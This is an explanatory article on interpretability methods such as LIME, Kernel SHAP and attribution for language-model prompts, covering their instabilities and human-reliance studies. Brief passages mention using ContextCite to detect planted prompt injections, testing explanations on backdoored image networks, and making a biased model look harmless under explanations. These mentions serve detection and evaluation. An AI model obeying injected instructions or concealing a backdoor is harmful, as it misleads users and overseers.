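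Ribeiro and colleagues chose the exponential kernel because it seemed reasonable. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) instead derived the weights from the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's winnings fairly among its members.

A piece's Shapley value is how much adding it changes the output, averaged over every order in which the pieces can be added one at a time. In "not bad", if "not" comes first, it changes the output by 0 and "bad" then adds 0.3. If "bad" comes first, it changes the output by −0.4 and "not" then adds 0.7. The averages are +0.35 for "not" and −0.05 for "bad".

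These Shapley values match the coefficients of the equal-weights fit above, but only because the review has two words. The baselines still differ. The Shapley baseline is the model's actual output for the empty text, so 0.5 + 0.35 − 0.05 gives exactly 0.8, the model's output for the full review. The equal-weights fit predicts 0.63 for the same review.

Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only weights with three properties:

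- The baseline and the weights add up to the model's prediction.
- A piece that is missing from the original input gets a weight of zero.
- If the model changes so that a piece contributes more, or the same, whatever the other pieces are, the piece's weight doesn't fall.

They also prove that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if it drops the complexity term and gives each copy the weight

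(*M* − 1) / (*C*(*M*, *s*) × *s* × (*M* − *s*))

where *M* is the number of pieces, *s* is how many of them the copy keeps, and *C*(*M*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* pieces out of *M*. This version of the regression is called Kernel SHAP.

With ten pieces, Kernel SHAP gives a weight of 0.1 to a copy that keeps nine pieces or only one, and 0.0014 to a copy that keeps five. It gives infinite weight to the full input and the empty one, which forces the sum to match the model exactly for both. LIME's kernel would give the empty input the smallest weight. LIME thus describes how the model behaves near the input, while Kernel SHAP divides up the difference between the model's outputs for the full and empty inputs.

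*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) treats Kernel SHAP and similar methods as a single procedure with different settings. In that view, the kernel is a rule for how often to draw each kind of copy, since drawing a copy twice as often has the same effect on average as doubling its weight. The choice of kernel still matters. An earlier version of the work, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), reports that the two kernels divide the credit for non-linear effects quite differently.

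Lundberg and Lee's theorem removes an arbitrary choice, but only for people who want all three properties. Someone who wants to know what small changes would do to "not bad" may learn more from the weights +0.7 and +0.3, although they don't add up to the prediction. Kernel SHAP also drops LIME's limit on the length of an explanation, so every piece can have a weight. An exact answer requires running the model on every combination of pieces, over a million for 20 pieces, so in practice people use a sample of the combinations.

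### From classifiers to language models

LIME needs a number to predict, but a language model produces text, and removing a sentence from its prompt may change the whole answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by keeping the original answer fixed and calculating how likely the model would have been to write it from a different prompt. This is possible because a language model assigns a probability to each successive piece of text.

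ContextCite alters the prompt by removing each sentence in its documents with 50% probability. For each altered prompt, it converts the probability of the original answer into log-odds, then uses the Lasso to fit a weight for every sentence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe this as roughly LIME with a uniform kernel, since every altered prompt counts equally.

In ContextCite's tests, 32 altered prompts were enough to match or beat simpler methods, such as removing one sentence at a time. One example had 98 sentences. So few prompts can be enough because an answer usually depends on only a handful of sentences, and the number of prompts the Lasso needs grows mainly with the number of those sentences. *TokenShapley* (2025) tested ContextCite on 500 questions that each required finding one item in a long list. ContextCite found the right source 81% to 83% of the time with eight altered prompts,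 and every time with 64. The test was easy, though, because a plain text search also finds every answer.

The weights show which sentences led the model to its answer, whether or not they support it. A sentence that the model misread should therefore get a high weight. This also helps catch prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in a document. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted such instructions, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. A sentence may get no weight, however, if it states a fact that the model already learned in training.

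A weighted sum works poorly when several sentences contain the same information. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.9 if either of two sentences is present and 0.1 if neither is. Removing one sentence at a time leaves the probability at 0.9, so neither seems to matter. A linear fit to the probabilities that weights all four combinations equally gives each sentence +0.4 and predicts an impossible 1.1 when both are present. Fitting log-odds instead keeps the predicted probabilities between 0 and 1, but the effects of the two sentences still aren't additive.

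*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) therefore includes combinations of pieces. It fits boosted decision trees to the model's outputs for altered prompts, then extracts the most important combinations from the trees. On four tasks, this predicted the outputs about 15% to 25% better than a Lasso without combinations, which stopped improving even with more altered prompts. But for an input with 100 pieces, the experiments used about 1,300 to 5,300 altered prompts, far more than ContextCite's 32. The full list may also have about 200 terms, so it is more faithful but much harder to read.

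*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) applies a form of Kernel SHAP to whole documents that a search system has retrieved for a language model, and also holds the original answer fixed. With up to five documents, it can try every combination. Beyond that, it draws ten samples per document, so ten documents need 100 samples instead of 1,024. It is unclear whether Shapley weights are a good choice for language models. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared the two kernels and found that removing ContextCite's top-ranked sentences lowered the answer's probability more than removing Kernel SHAP's, especially when both methods had few samples.

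Even 32 extra runs per answer can take too much compute. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, a method that is trained once and then reused for many answers. AT2 uses the model's attention weights, which record how strongly each part of the network draws on each earlier word. It learns from altered prompts which of these weights predict the effect of removing text. Training takes about 64,000 runs, as many as ContextCite needs for 2,000 answers. After that, explaining an answer takes less time than a single run and is about as accurate as fitting a separate sum with many altered prompts. AT2 can also trace an answer back to the intermediate "thoughts" that a reasoning model writes before answering. However, it needs access to the model's internals, so it is not a black-box method.

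Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, point out that fitted sums are not guaranteed to be accurate for modern models. They estimate the effect of removing each token (a word or part of one) separately, which corresponds to LIME with an extremely narrow kernel. They calculate how the output responds when many tokens fade slightly in random combinations, rather than deleting tokens, and work out the individual effects from that. They prove that the number of model evaluations needed depends on the desired accuracy and not on the length of the prompt, and that no method with the same kind of access can do substantially better. The proof assumes that interactions between tokens weaken quickly as they become more complicated, and their measurements on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, were consistent with this. Each evaluation takes more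 computation than an ordinary run, and the method needs access to the model's internals.

Many commercial language models return only text, without probabilities. One solution is to have the model answer each altered prompt and measure how similar the new answer is to the original one. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) compares several such measures for use with a variant of LIME. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, instead train a separate network on a model's past prompts and answers to score how well their sentences fit together. A second network learns from those scores to identify the influential prompt sentences. Once trained, it can do this without access to the language model. But sentences can fit together because they share a topic, even if one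 did not influence the other. Rezaee and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds associations rather than causes.

Nearly all these methods also depend on what happens when text is deleted. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "He" refers to John, so the deletion changes the meaning of the last sentence. Deleting single words is worse, since it often leaves text that nobody would write. *LIME-LLM* (2026) instead has a language model fill the gaps with fluent alternatives. In tests on sentiment, toxicity and syntax, this raised the AUC by 34% to 135% over standard LIME. Since an AUC can't exceed 1, the largest gain means that standard LIME scored below 0.43 in at least one comparison, which is worse than guessing.

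## When are LIME's explanations wrong or unstable?

To check whether LIME finds the features a model uses, researchers need a model whose features they already know. Ribeiro and colleagues trained two kinds of readable model, logistic regressions and decision trees, to recognise positive reviews of books and DVDs. They restricted the models so that no prediction depended on more than ten words, then had LIME pick ten words for each test review. On average, LIME picked over 90% of the words the model used, for both kinds of model and both kinds of review. An alternative method, removing words one at a time, worked much worse on the trees because losing a single word often leaves a tree's prediction unchanged.

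This is good evidence that LIME can find the relevant pieces when there are few of them, but the test didn't check the size or sign of the weights. Nobody can repeat it on a large neural network, because nobody has a list of the words that matter to one, and the list might contain hundreds. The conditions were also favourable, because Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 altered copies of each review, three times as many as in their timing test, and tuned LIME's settings beforehand.

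*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* proves that LIME's default method for tables gives a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise, to any column the model ignores. LIME's mistakes therefore mostly concern variables the model uses.

### Repeated runs and similar inputs

LIME chooses its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same input can give different weights. In *BayLIME*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) used LIME to explain why an image network had labelled a photograph "Bernese mountain dog". With a limit of 20 seconds, enough for about 100 copies on their computer, three runs highlighted noticeably different parts of the picture. They also explained predictions of house prices 200 times each and measured how well the resulting rankings of the variables agreed. Agreement was low with fewer than about 200 copies but rose quickly with more.

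One remedy is to use more copies. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that for a linear model the random error shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so quadrupling the copies halves the error. This takes little time when the model is fast, but at the speed of the dog example, 5,000 copies would take about 17 minutes.

Users can also test for instability by running LIME several times. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) averages the similarity between every pair of runs, so a score of 1 means they all agree. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) reports very consistent weights over ten runs on a fault-detection task. But agreement rules out only random error, because a misleading weight can be the same in every run.

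BayLIME steadies the weights by combining them with an estimate made beforehand, which statisticians call a prior. In the simplest case, with a single piece, the result is

(*λ* × prior + *m* × LIME's weight) / (*λ* + *m*)

where *λ* is how many observations the prior is worth and *m* is how many the new copies are worth. Suppose the prior is 0.3, *λ* is 200 and *m* is 100. If LIME gives a weight of 0.1 in one run and 0.5 in another, BayLIME turns these into 0.23 and 0.37. The prior can come from explanations of similar inputs or from a different explanation method. Without any real prior information, BayLIME was no steadier than LIME. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prior could make the explanations "consistently and robustly bad".

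The BayLIME paper also tested the accuracy of explanations, using networks with a planted backdoor, a small pattern in the image that forces a wrong answer. A good explanation should highlight that pattern. On a scale where 1 means perfect overlap with the pattern, LIME scored 0.385 for one type of backdoor and 0.599 for another. A specialised backdoor detector scored 0 and 0.150. BayLIME, which used the detector's output as its prior, scored 0.406 and 0.637, only slightly better than LIME.

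Recent comparisons generally find SHAP more stable than LIME. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, repeatedly explained 120 predictions of an income model with both methods and found LIME 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than Kernel SHAP. The comparison was uneven, however, because Kernel SHAP ran the model on about 60,000 inputs for each explanation and LIME on 5,000. SHAP was also more stable in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026), which tested business data, and in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), which used the explanations to audit models for fairness. Part of this advantage may come from versions of SHAP that calculate Shapley values exactly for tree-based models, without random sampling.

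Some instability has causes other than random sampling. Molnar's chapter *LIME* describes a simulation in which two very similar inputs got very different explanations. In tables, one cause is that LIME divides values into quartiles. In the earlier example, the predicted risk rises steadily with age, and the third quartile begins at 50. LIME gives age a weight of −3.3 points for someone aged 49 and +3.3 for someone aged 51, although the model's predictions for them differ by only 0.4 points. Using more copies would make these two weights more precise but wouldn't bring them closer together.

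### How the kernel width can reverse a weight

Garreau and von Luxburg worked out exactly how the kernel width, which controls how local an explanation is, affects the weights for a linear model, *a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*, when the data follow a bell curve and LIME divides each variable into quartiles. As the number of copies grows, the weight for variable *j* approaches

*a*ⱼ × (average of *x*ⱼ inside the input's quartile − average of *x*ⱼ outside it)

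where the averages are over the altered copies and nearer copies count more. (Their own formula looks more complicated, but it amounts to this.)

LIME's weight for a variable is proportional to the variable's true slope, so it is zero if the model ignores the variable. The weights also stabilise with enough copies. Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME 20 times on the model 10*x*₁ − 10*x*₂, with eight further variables that the model didn't use. The weights were close to 11.4 for *x*₁, −4.1 for *x*₂ and zero for the rest.

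*x*₁ and *x*₂ matter equally in this model, but LIME made one look almost three times as important as the other. When Garreau and von Luxburg reduced the kernel width from 1 to 0.53, the weight on *x*₂ disappeared. They conclude that users shouldn't read much into the size of the weights.

Suppose a variable has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the model's output rises by 10 for each unit the variable increases. The input's value is 0.5, in the quartile from 0 to 0.67.

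| Kernel width | Average inside the quartile | Average outside | LIME's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.01 | +3.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.65 | −2.7 |

With a wide kernel, the copies outside the quartile come from the whole range and average about zero. A narrow kernel counts only copies close to 0.5, which is near the top of the quartile, so most of the outside copies that still count lie just above the quartile. Their values are higher than those inside, so the weight turns negative even though the model's output always rises with the variable.

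The released software avoids this problem. It measures distance by how many of a copy's columns fall outside the original's quartile, so copies don't count for more just because their values are closer to the original. The two averages and a linear model's weights therefore stay the same at any kernel width. But *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* proves that a weight can still fall to zero at certain widths, though only when the model's variables interact, as the words in "not bad" do.

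Turning off the quartiles doesn't solve the problem either, because the slope of a straight line fitted to a curve depends on how much of the curve it covers. In Molnar's one-variable example, three kernel widths make the variable's effect look negative, positive or absent. Molnar calls the choice of neighbourhood LIME's biggest problem and can only advise users to try several widths and see whether the explanations make sense. Zhao and colleagues point out that this can introduce bias, since a user may settle on the width that gives the expected answer. BayLIME's weights depend less on the width because its prior doesn't depend on it, but this helps only if the prior is good.

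### Inputs unlike any real data

LIME varies the columns of a table separately, ignoring correlations between them, so it can produce very unrealistic rows. In a standard data set on breast tumours, the average radius and average perimeter of the cell nuclei are almost perfectly correlated. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, randomly changed the two measurements independently, and a detector flagged 66% of the resulting rows as unusual. When the changes preserved the correlation, it flagged only 12%. The model's training data contained nothing like these unrealistic rows, so its predictions for them may be arbitrary, but LIME still fits its weights to those predictions.

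Some tables store a person's occupation in separate yes-or-no columns, one for each job. Patel notes that LIME can then generate records of people with two occupations or none. Users can prevent this by telling the software to treat occupation as a single variable.

To measure the effect on explanations, Burger used a model that predicts income from six variables, including age, occupation and weekly working hours. For each of 250 people, Burger fitted LIME's weighted sum to different kinds of sample, with the quartiles turned off, and compared each sum with the model's predictions for the 50 most similar real people in a separate set.

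| Source of the samples | Flagged as unusual | Mean squared error | Top variable differs from first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar real people | 4.2% | 0.0064 | – |
| The same, drawn again | 4.2% | 0.0064 | 8.0% |
| The same, with every column shuffled | 4.8% | 0.0066 | 20.4% |
| LIME's own method | 35.9% | 0.0172 | 90.0% |

The sums based on LIME's own samples had almost three times the error of the others, and usually ranked a different variable first. LIME draws its samples from the whole population instead of from similar people, which is a likelier cause than the unrealistic combinations in those samples. Shuffling the columns also breaks up the natural combinations, and that hardly raised the error. Burger cautions that the experiment can't separate the possible causes. Only 0.2% of LIME's samples were physically impossible, with a negative age, for instance, or a working week longer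 than 168 hours.

Sampling from real records, as in the first row, is one possible fix, but if radius and perimeter always change together, no sample shows what the model does when only one of them changes. We then can't tell from the weights which one it uses. The same ambiguity affected urea and creatinine in the pneumonia example. LIME avoids it by varying the columns separately, which is also why it can give an ignored column a weight of zero.

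Molnar's chapter also warns that a developer can make a biased model look harmless under explanations of this kind.

### Effects that a weighted sum can't express

LIME's weighted sum misses combinations such as "not bad" and can't fit a curve. The fit may be worst close to the input, where accuracy matters most.

Burger tested how closely a local surrogate matches a small neural network that separates two interlocking crescents of points. The inputs to explain were 50 points on the boundary between the crescents, where the network gave a probability of about 50%. For each one, Burger fitted a logistic regression as the surrogate, using random points scattered around the input. The mean squared error was 0.054 overall but 0.109 within a distance of 0.3 from the input. Only 4% of the test points were that close, so they had little effect on the overall figure. At the inputs, the surrogate's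 probability differed from the network's by 19 percentage points on average. Burger didn't use LIME's kernel, which gives more weight to nearby points and might have reduced the error.

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed using the measured fit to choose a different kind of surrogate where a weighted sum fits badly. But the crescents show that an average over the whole neighbourhood can hide a poor fit near the input. A good fit also doesn't guarantee the right weights. In Burger's income test, the sums from the original and shuffled samples were almost equally accurate, but they ranked different variables first for a fifth of the people. Patel similarly found that LIME's weights changed while the quality of its fit stayed almost constant.

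Decision trees cause a further problem because their cut-offs may not match LIME's quartiles. For example, a tree may split at age 30, inside a quartile that runs from 25 to 50. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* warns that explanations of tree-based models can contain misleading artefacts.

Some alternatives to LIME's weighted sum can express more, but they are harder to read than a list of six words. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* replaces the sum with a tree-shaped neural network, and ProxySPEX, described earlier, adds terms for combinations of inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate weights for each input can't represent some very simple functions, even ones with only one group of correlated inputs, and recommends giving weights to whole groups.

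### Why explanation methods disagree

Patel cites Krishna and colleagues, who found that explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction and that practitioners resolve the disagreements with improvised rules of thumb. In the "not bad" example, LIME with a fairly narrow kernel gives "bad" a positive weight, while the word's Shapley value is negative.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats LIME as a general recipe in which each choice of samples and kernel defines a different method. A disagreement like this therefore doesn't show that either method has malfunctioned. Here the positive weight describes the effect of "bad" near the full phrase, and the negative weight describes its average effect.

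A user who runs several methods can pick whichever result is most convenient. Users can prevent this by deciding what they want to know, and which method to use for it, before they see any weights.

### Questions that some attributions can't answer

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large class of methods can't reliably answer certain practical questions. Their theorem covers every attribution method that has two properties:

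- It is complete, meaning that the weights add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction over some baseline data.
- It is linear, meaning that if the model is a sum of separate curves, each variable's weight depends only on its own curve.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks, have both properties. The questions are about how the prediction changes when one variable moves slightly from its current value. For example, a rejected borrower may want to know whether a higher income would help, or a doctor may ask whether an X-ray model reacts to a watermark.

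Suppose a loan model uses only income. It gives an applicant a 50% chance of approval, and the average over all applicants is 30%. Completeness requires the weights to add up to the difference, so income gets +20 points. The model's output could be rising or falling at this applicant's income, since its outputs at much higher or lower incomes can bring the average to 30% in either case. The weight is the same whether the output is rising or falling, so the applicant can't learn from it whether earning more would help.

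Formally, the user has to decide between two possible behaviours, such as rising and falling, from the weights alone. Specificity is the lowest chance, over all models with the first behaviour, that the user identifies it correctly. Sensitivity is the same for the second behaviour. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

and a coin toss also achieves 1. The theorem assumes that some baseline data lie outside the neighbourhood in question and that the class of models is flexible enough to bend there, as ordinary neural networks are. It is a worst-case result, so the weights may still be informative about the models that people actually train. But even for a very simple family of curves, *ax*ⁿ − *x* with a random *a*, Bilodeau and colleagues show that the weight has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time under certain conditions.

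LIME is neither complete nor linear in the sense Bilodeau and colleagues use, so their theorem doesn't cover it. They did test it, though, in experiments with neural networks on five tables and three sets of images. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. LIME and two methods based on the model's gradient were sometimes much better than guessing on the tables, but no method did much better than guessing on the images.

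The version of LIME that most people use may perform worse than these results suggest. Bilodeau and colleagues sampled close to the input and didn't use quartiles, while the released software by default compares one quartile with the other three. The default version therefore depends on distant data, much as SHAP does. In the earlier age example, a 30-year-old gets a negative weight although the predicted risk rises with age, so default LIME can give the wrong direction even for a straight line.

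Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) give a more general result in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other inputs more than the prediction alone does. SHAP fails this test for decision trees of unlimited depth, and gradients fail it for smooth functions in general. SHAP becomes informative when the user knows that the tree is shallow, and gradients when the user knows that the function changes slowly. They mention LIME as a variant of the gradient but don't prove a separate result for it. They suggest supplying facts about the model's stability with explanations, and consider the problem less serious for debugging than for legal or safety-critical uses.

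Users can avoid these limits by testing the model directly. For example, they can raise the income and run the model again to see whether a higher income would help. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs are needed to tell whether a model reacts to a variable, assuming that its output never changes faster than its input. If changing the variable by up to 5% can change the output by at least 1%, five runs detect this 92% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows very quickly with the number of variables. It is about 20,000 for ten variables that may vary together, such as the pixels of a watermark.

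## Do readable models and explanations help people judge a model?

An accurate explanation may not help the person reading it. Developers need to find a model's flaws before anyone relies on it, and users need to decide whether to accept a particular prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues' 2016 experiments mostly concerned finding flaws, and the results were encouraging. Larger controlled studies have since tested whether readable models and explanations improve individual decisions, and found much less benefit.

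### The 2016 experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity to test the newsgroup classifier that relied on words such as "Posting". Its accuracy was 57.3% on these pages, compared with 94.0% on held-out messages. They then trained a second classifier after removing many of the misleading words by hand. It scored 88.6% on the messages and 69.0% on the web pages, so anyone who compared the two on held-out messages would have picked the one that did worse on the web pages.

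Ribeiro and colleagues then asked crowd workers which classifier would do better in the real world. Each worker saw six messages, with up to six words from each classifier's explanation. When LIME produced the explanations and submodular pick chose the messages, workers picked the better classifier 89% of the time. Workers did worse with randomly chosen messages. A simpler explanation method, removing words one at a time, also worked well.

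No group judged the classifiers without explanations, so the only baseline is the 50% expected from guessing. However, Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people looked at many mistakes on the same newsgroup data without noticing the problem. The flaw was also unusually easy to spot once LIME had listed the words, because "Posting" obviously has nothing to do with religion.

In a second experiment, workers tried to repair the worse classifier. Ten people each looked at explanations of ten messages and marked words to delete. The computer retrained the classifier separately for each person, and five new workers repeated the process on each of the ten results. A third round produced 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages improved, although the workers had never seen those pages and knew nothing about machine learning. The three rounds took about 11 minutes in total and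 removed about 200 words. This experiment gives stronger evidence than the first because it measures an improvement in the classifier, but we don't know how well people would have done with a plain list of common words.

In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight of the predictions were correct, but the classifier mistook a husky on snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations.

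| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The sample was small, and no control group looked at the photographs twice without explanations. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway. The experiment also didn't include a good classifier, so it can't show whether explanations would reduce trust in good models too.

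### A readable model of apartment prices

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. Some used a model with two variables, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others used one with eight. Within each group, half could see the coefficients and half saw only the predictions. The predictions were the same for everyone on nearly all the apartments, so any difference in behaviour on those had to come from how the model was presented.

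The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group without a model. The others guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. People who could see the two-variable model were clearly the best at guessing its predictions, so it was more simulatable in Lipton's sense. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-variable model as a black box. The experiment was large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000. Following the model more closely would have helped, because it was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments.

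Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see that coefficient stayed closer to the bad prediction than people who couldn't. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with a visible model also made larger errors than people with a black box, and people with no model did best.

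A second experiment, with prices closer to the American average, gave much the same results. In the third, people estimated all the prices before they saw a model, and seeing its coefficients no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers had distracted people from the apartment, so in the fourth experiment they warned some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning improved the estimates, and seeing the coefficients again made people worse at correcting the model's mistakes only when they had not been warned.

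The participants were members of the public who had just seen the model for the first time. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that they themselves used the coefficients to design the unusual apartments, because the large value the model gave to a bathroom showed them where it would fail. The asthma rule exposed a problem in the pneumonia data in a similar way. A readable model may therefore help someone who has time to look for its weaknesses, even if it doesn't help a user notice them in the middle of another task.

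### Explanations and over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting a model's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. A good explanation should reduce both. Many earlier studies couldn't show whether explanations did this, because the model was far more accurate than the people it advised. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the model 87%, and people with the model's help 75%. With a gap that large, anything that persuades people to agree with the model will raise their accuracy, though they would be more accurate still if they copied all its answers.

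Bansal, Wu and colleagues, including Ribeiro, made the comparison fairer in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) by choosing questions on which the model was about as accurate as people. The 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The model classified 84% of the reviews correctly, with 50 reviews of each kind, and answered 65% of the 20 logic questions correctly. Participants earned a bonus for scoring above 90% on the reviews, which they couldn't do by copying the model.

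About 100 people worked under each condition. Some had no help, some saw the model's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, LIME highlighted the words that had influenced the model most. No automatic method gave reasonable explanations for the logic questions, so a researcher wrote those explanations.

For the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the model's answer and confidence, they were right 89% of the time, better than people or the model alone. Adding LIME's highlights gave 88%, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.24). The explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other two tasks either. Highlights chosen by a person instead of LIME didn't help significantly, so LIME's errors probably weren't the main problem.

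The average doesn't show that, on the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations for the model's preferred answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The model was wrong about only eight of the 50 beer reviews, so a gain of one percentage point on the other 42 would be enough to cancel a loss of five points on those eight. A company that looked only at overall accuracy would miss this change, which could matter a great deal if the model's mistakes had serious consequences.

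For the book reviews, by contrast, explanations improved people's accuracy by about 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these mistakes were obvious to people, who then learned to rely on the model less. They add that other differences between the tasks could also explain the result.

The researchers also tried highlighting the evidence for both answers whenever the model was unsure. People then agreed with its uncertain answers less often, as intended, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. Disagreeing with a model helps only if the person can find the right answer. Even so, on the beer reviews, 70% of participants found the model's help useful when a person had done this kind of highlighting, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. Asking users whether an explanation helped them is therefore a poor substitute for measuring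 their decisions.

### Data scientists reading the graphs

Crowd workers may lack the training to use these tools, so Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists look for problems in a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Six used an additive model with its curves, and five used SHAP to explain boosted trees. The researchers built six common problems into the task and asked a question about each. They counted a problem as found if the answer expressed any confusion, suspicion or wish for more tests.

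| Problem | How it appeared in the task | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Badly filled gaps | The age of 10% of high earners had become 38, the average | 4 of 11 |
| Outdated data | The incomes were from 1994 | 10 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Federal employees appeared under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant variables | Two columns recorded the same education | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary ranges | Working hours came in four broad bands | 3 of 11 |
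| Too little evidence | Participants had to improve the model using 20 mistakes | 8 of 11 |

Participants found 2.5 problems on average. The two that most people noticed hardly required the graphs, since anyone might doubt a model trained on 1994 incomes. The false ages produced a visible spike at 38, but one participant accepted it, saying "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Several participants trusted the tools partly because they were publicly available and popular.

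Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw explanations with scrambled labels, so that the least important variables appeared to be the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but about as willing as the others to put it into use. Overall, about two-thirds rated the model as ready for use. Only 5.6% of participants could accurately describe the meaning of the scores in an explanation of a single prediction, and more than half didn't understand them at all.

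The additive model did better than SHAP in some respects. People read its graphs more accurately and with less effort, and they were more suspicious of the model when the labels were scrambled. This supports readable models, at least for tabular data. Experience also helped, since people who had used machine learning for longer were less willing to use the model. Neither study had a group without a tool, so they show how often people misread these graphs but can't show whether people do better with the graphs than without them.

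LIME's charts can be just as confusing. Dieber and Kirrane (2020), in *Why model why?*, showed LIME's explanations of rain forecasts to six people, three of whom knew some machine learning. Only one could say why the model had made its prediction. All six struggled with the weights, because the numbers didn't seem to add up. In one chart, afternoon humidity had a weight of 0.31 towards rain, but the total probability of rain was only 0.21. LIME's weights needn't add up to the prediction, but the chart had no note explaining this. After a short explanation of the chart, participants' average rating of how well they could interpret it rose from 3.7 to 7.7 out of 10. This is weak evidence that they had learned to read it correctly, because there were only six of them and they rated their own understanding.

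### Who benefits, and on which tasks?

Explanations seem to help most when people can check them against something they already know. The crowd workers knew that "Posting" wasn't a religious word, and readers of book reviews could often see that the model was wrong. A person who can't solve a logic question is less able to spot a wrong answer that comes with a convincing argument. This would also explain a finding cited in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, that non-experts are more prone to over-reliance because they are less able to judge whether an answer is correct. Explanations may therefore not make up for a lack of expertise.

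The form of the explanation also matters. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites evidence that people given long written explanations tend to believe plausible ones without checking the reasoning. It proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, hypothesizing that this would reduce under-reliance without an equal rise in over-reliance. *From Text to Trust* (2025) describes a study that highlighted the parts of an explanation that matched the user's reasoning. People agreed with the model more often overall but were less likely to rely on it when they shouldn't.

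To find out whether an explanation adds anything, researchers have to separate its effect from that of the prediction. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) does this by showing the two at different stages of the same decision. It concludes that different tasks may need different kinds of support, and recommends measuring how well people recover from a model's errors as well as how much they trust it. In the husky experiment, the students said whether they trusted the classifier but never had to correct it, so the experiment measured only trust.

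## Does readability cost accuracy?

A readable model has to be small or simple in form, so it may miss patterns that a black box would find. How much accuracy it loses depends mainly on the data. The best readable models often come close to the accuracy of the best black boxes on tables whose columns mean something to a person, such as age or blood pressure, but no fully readable model comes close on images or text.

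### The disagreement

In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman argued that accuracy and simplicity usually conflict. He had recently developed random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. A forest usually predicts better than a single tree, but nobody can follow hundreds of trees at once.

*Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), a companion to the LIME paper, recommends training whatever model works best and explaining it separately. Its main example is judging whether a sentence is positive. The vocabulary is too large for a short list of rules, a small tree or an additive model, and words also change each other's meaning, as "not" does in "not bad".

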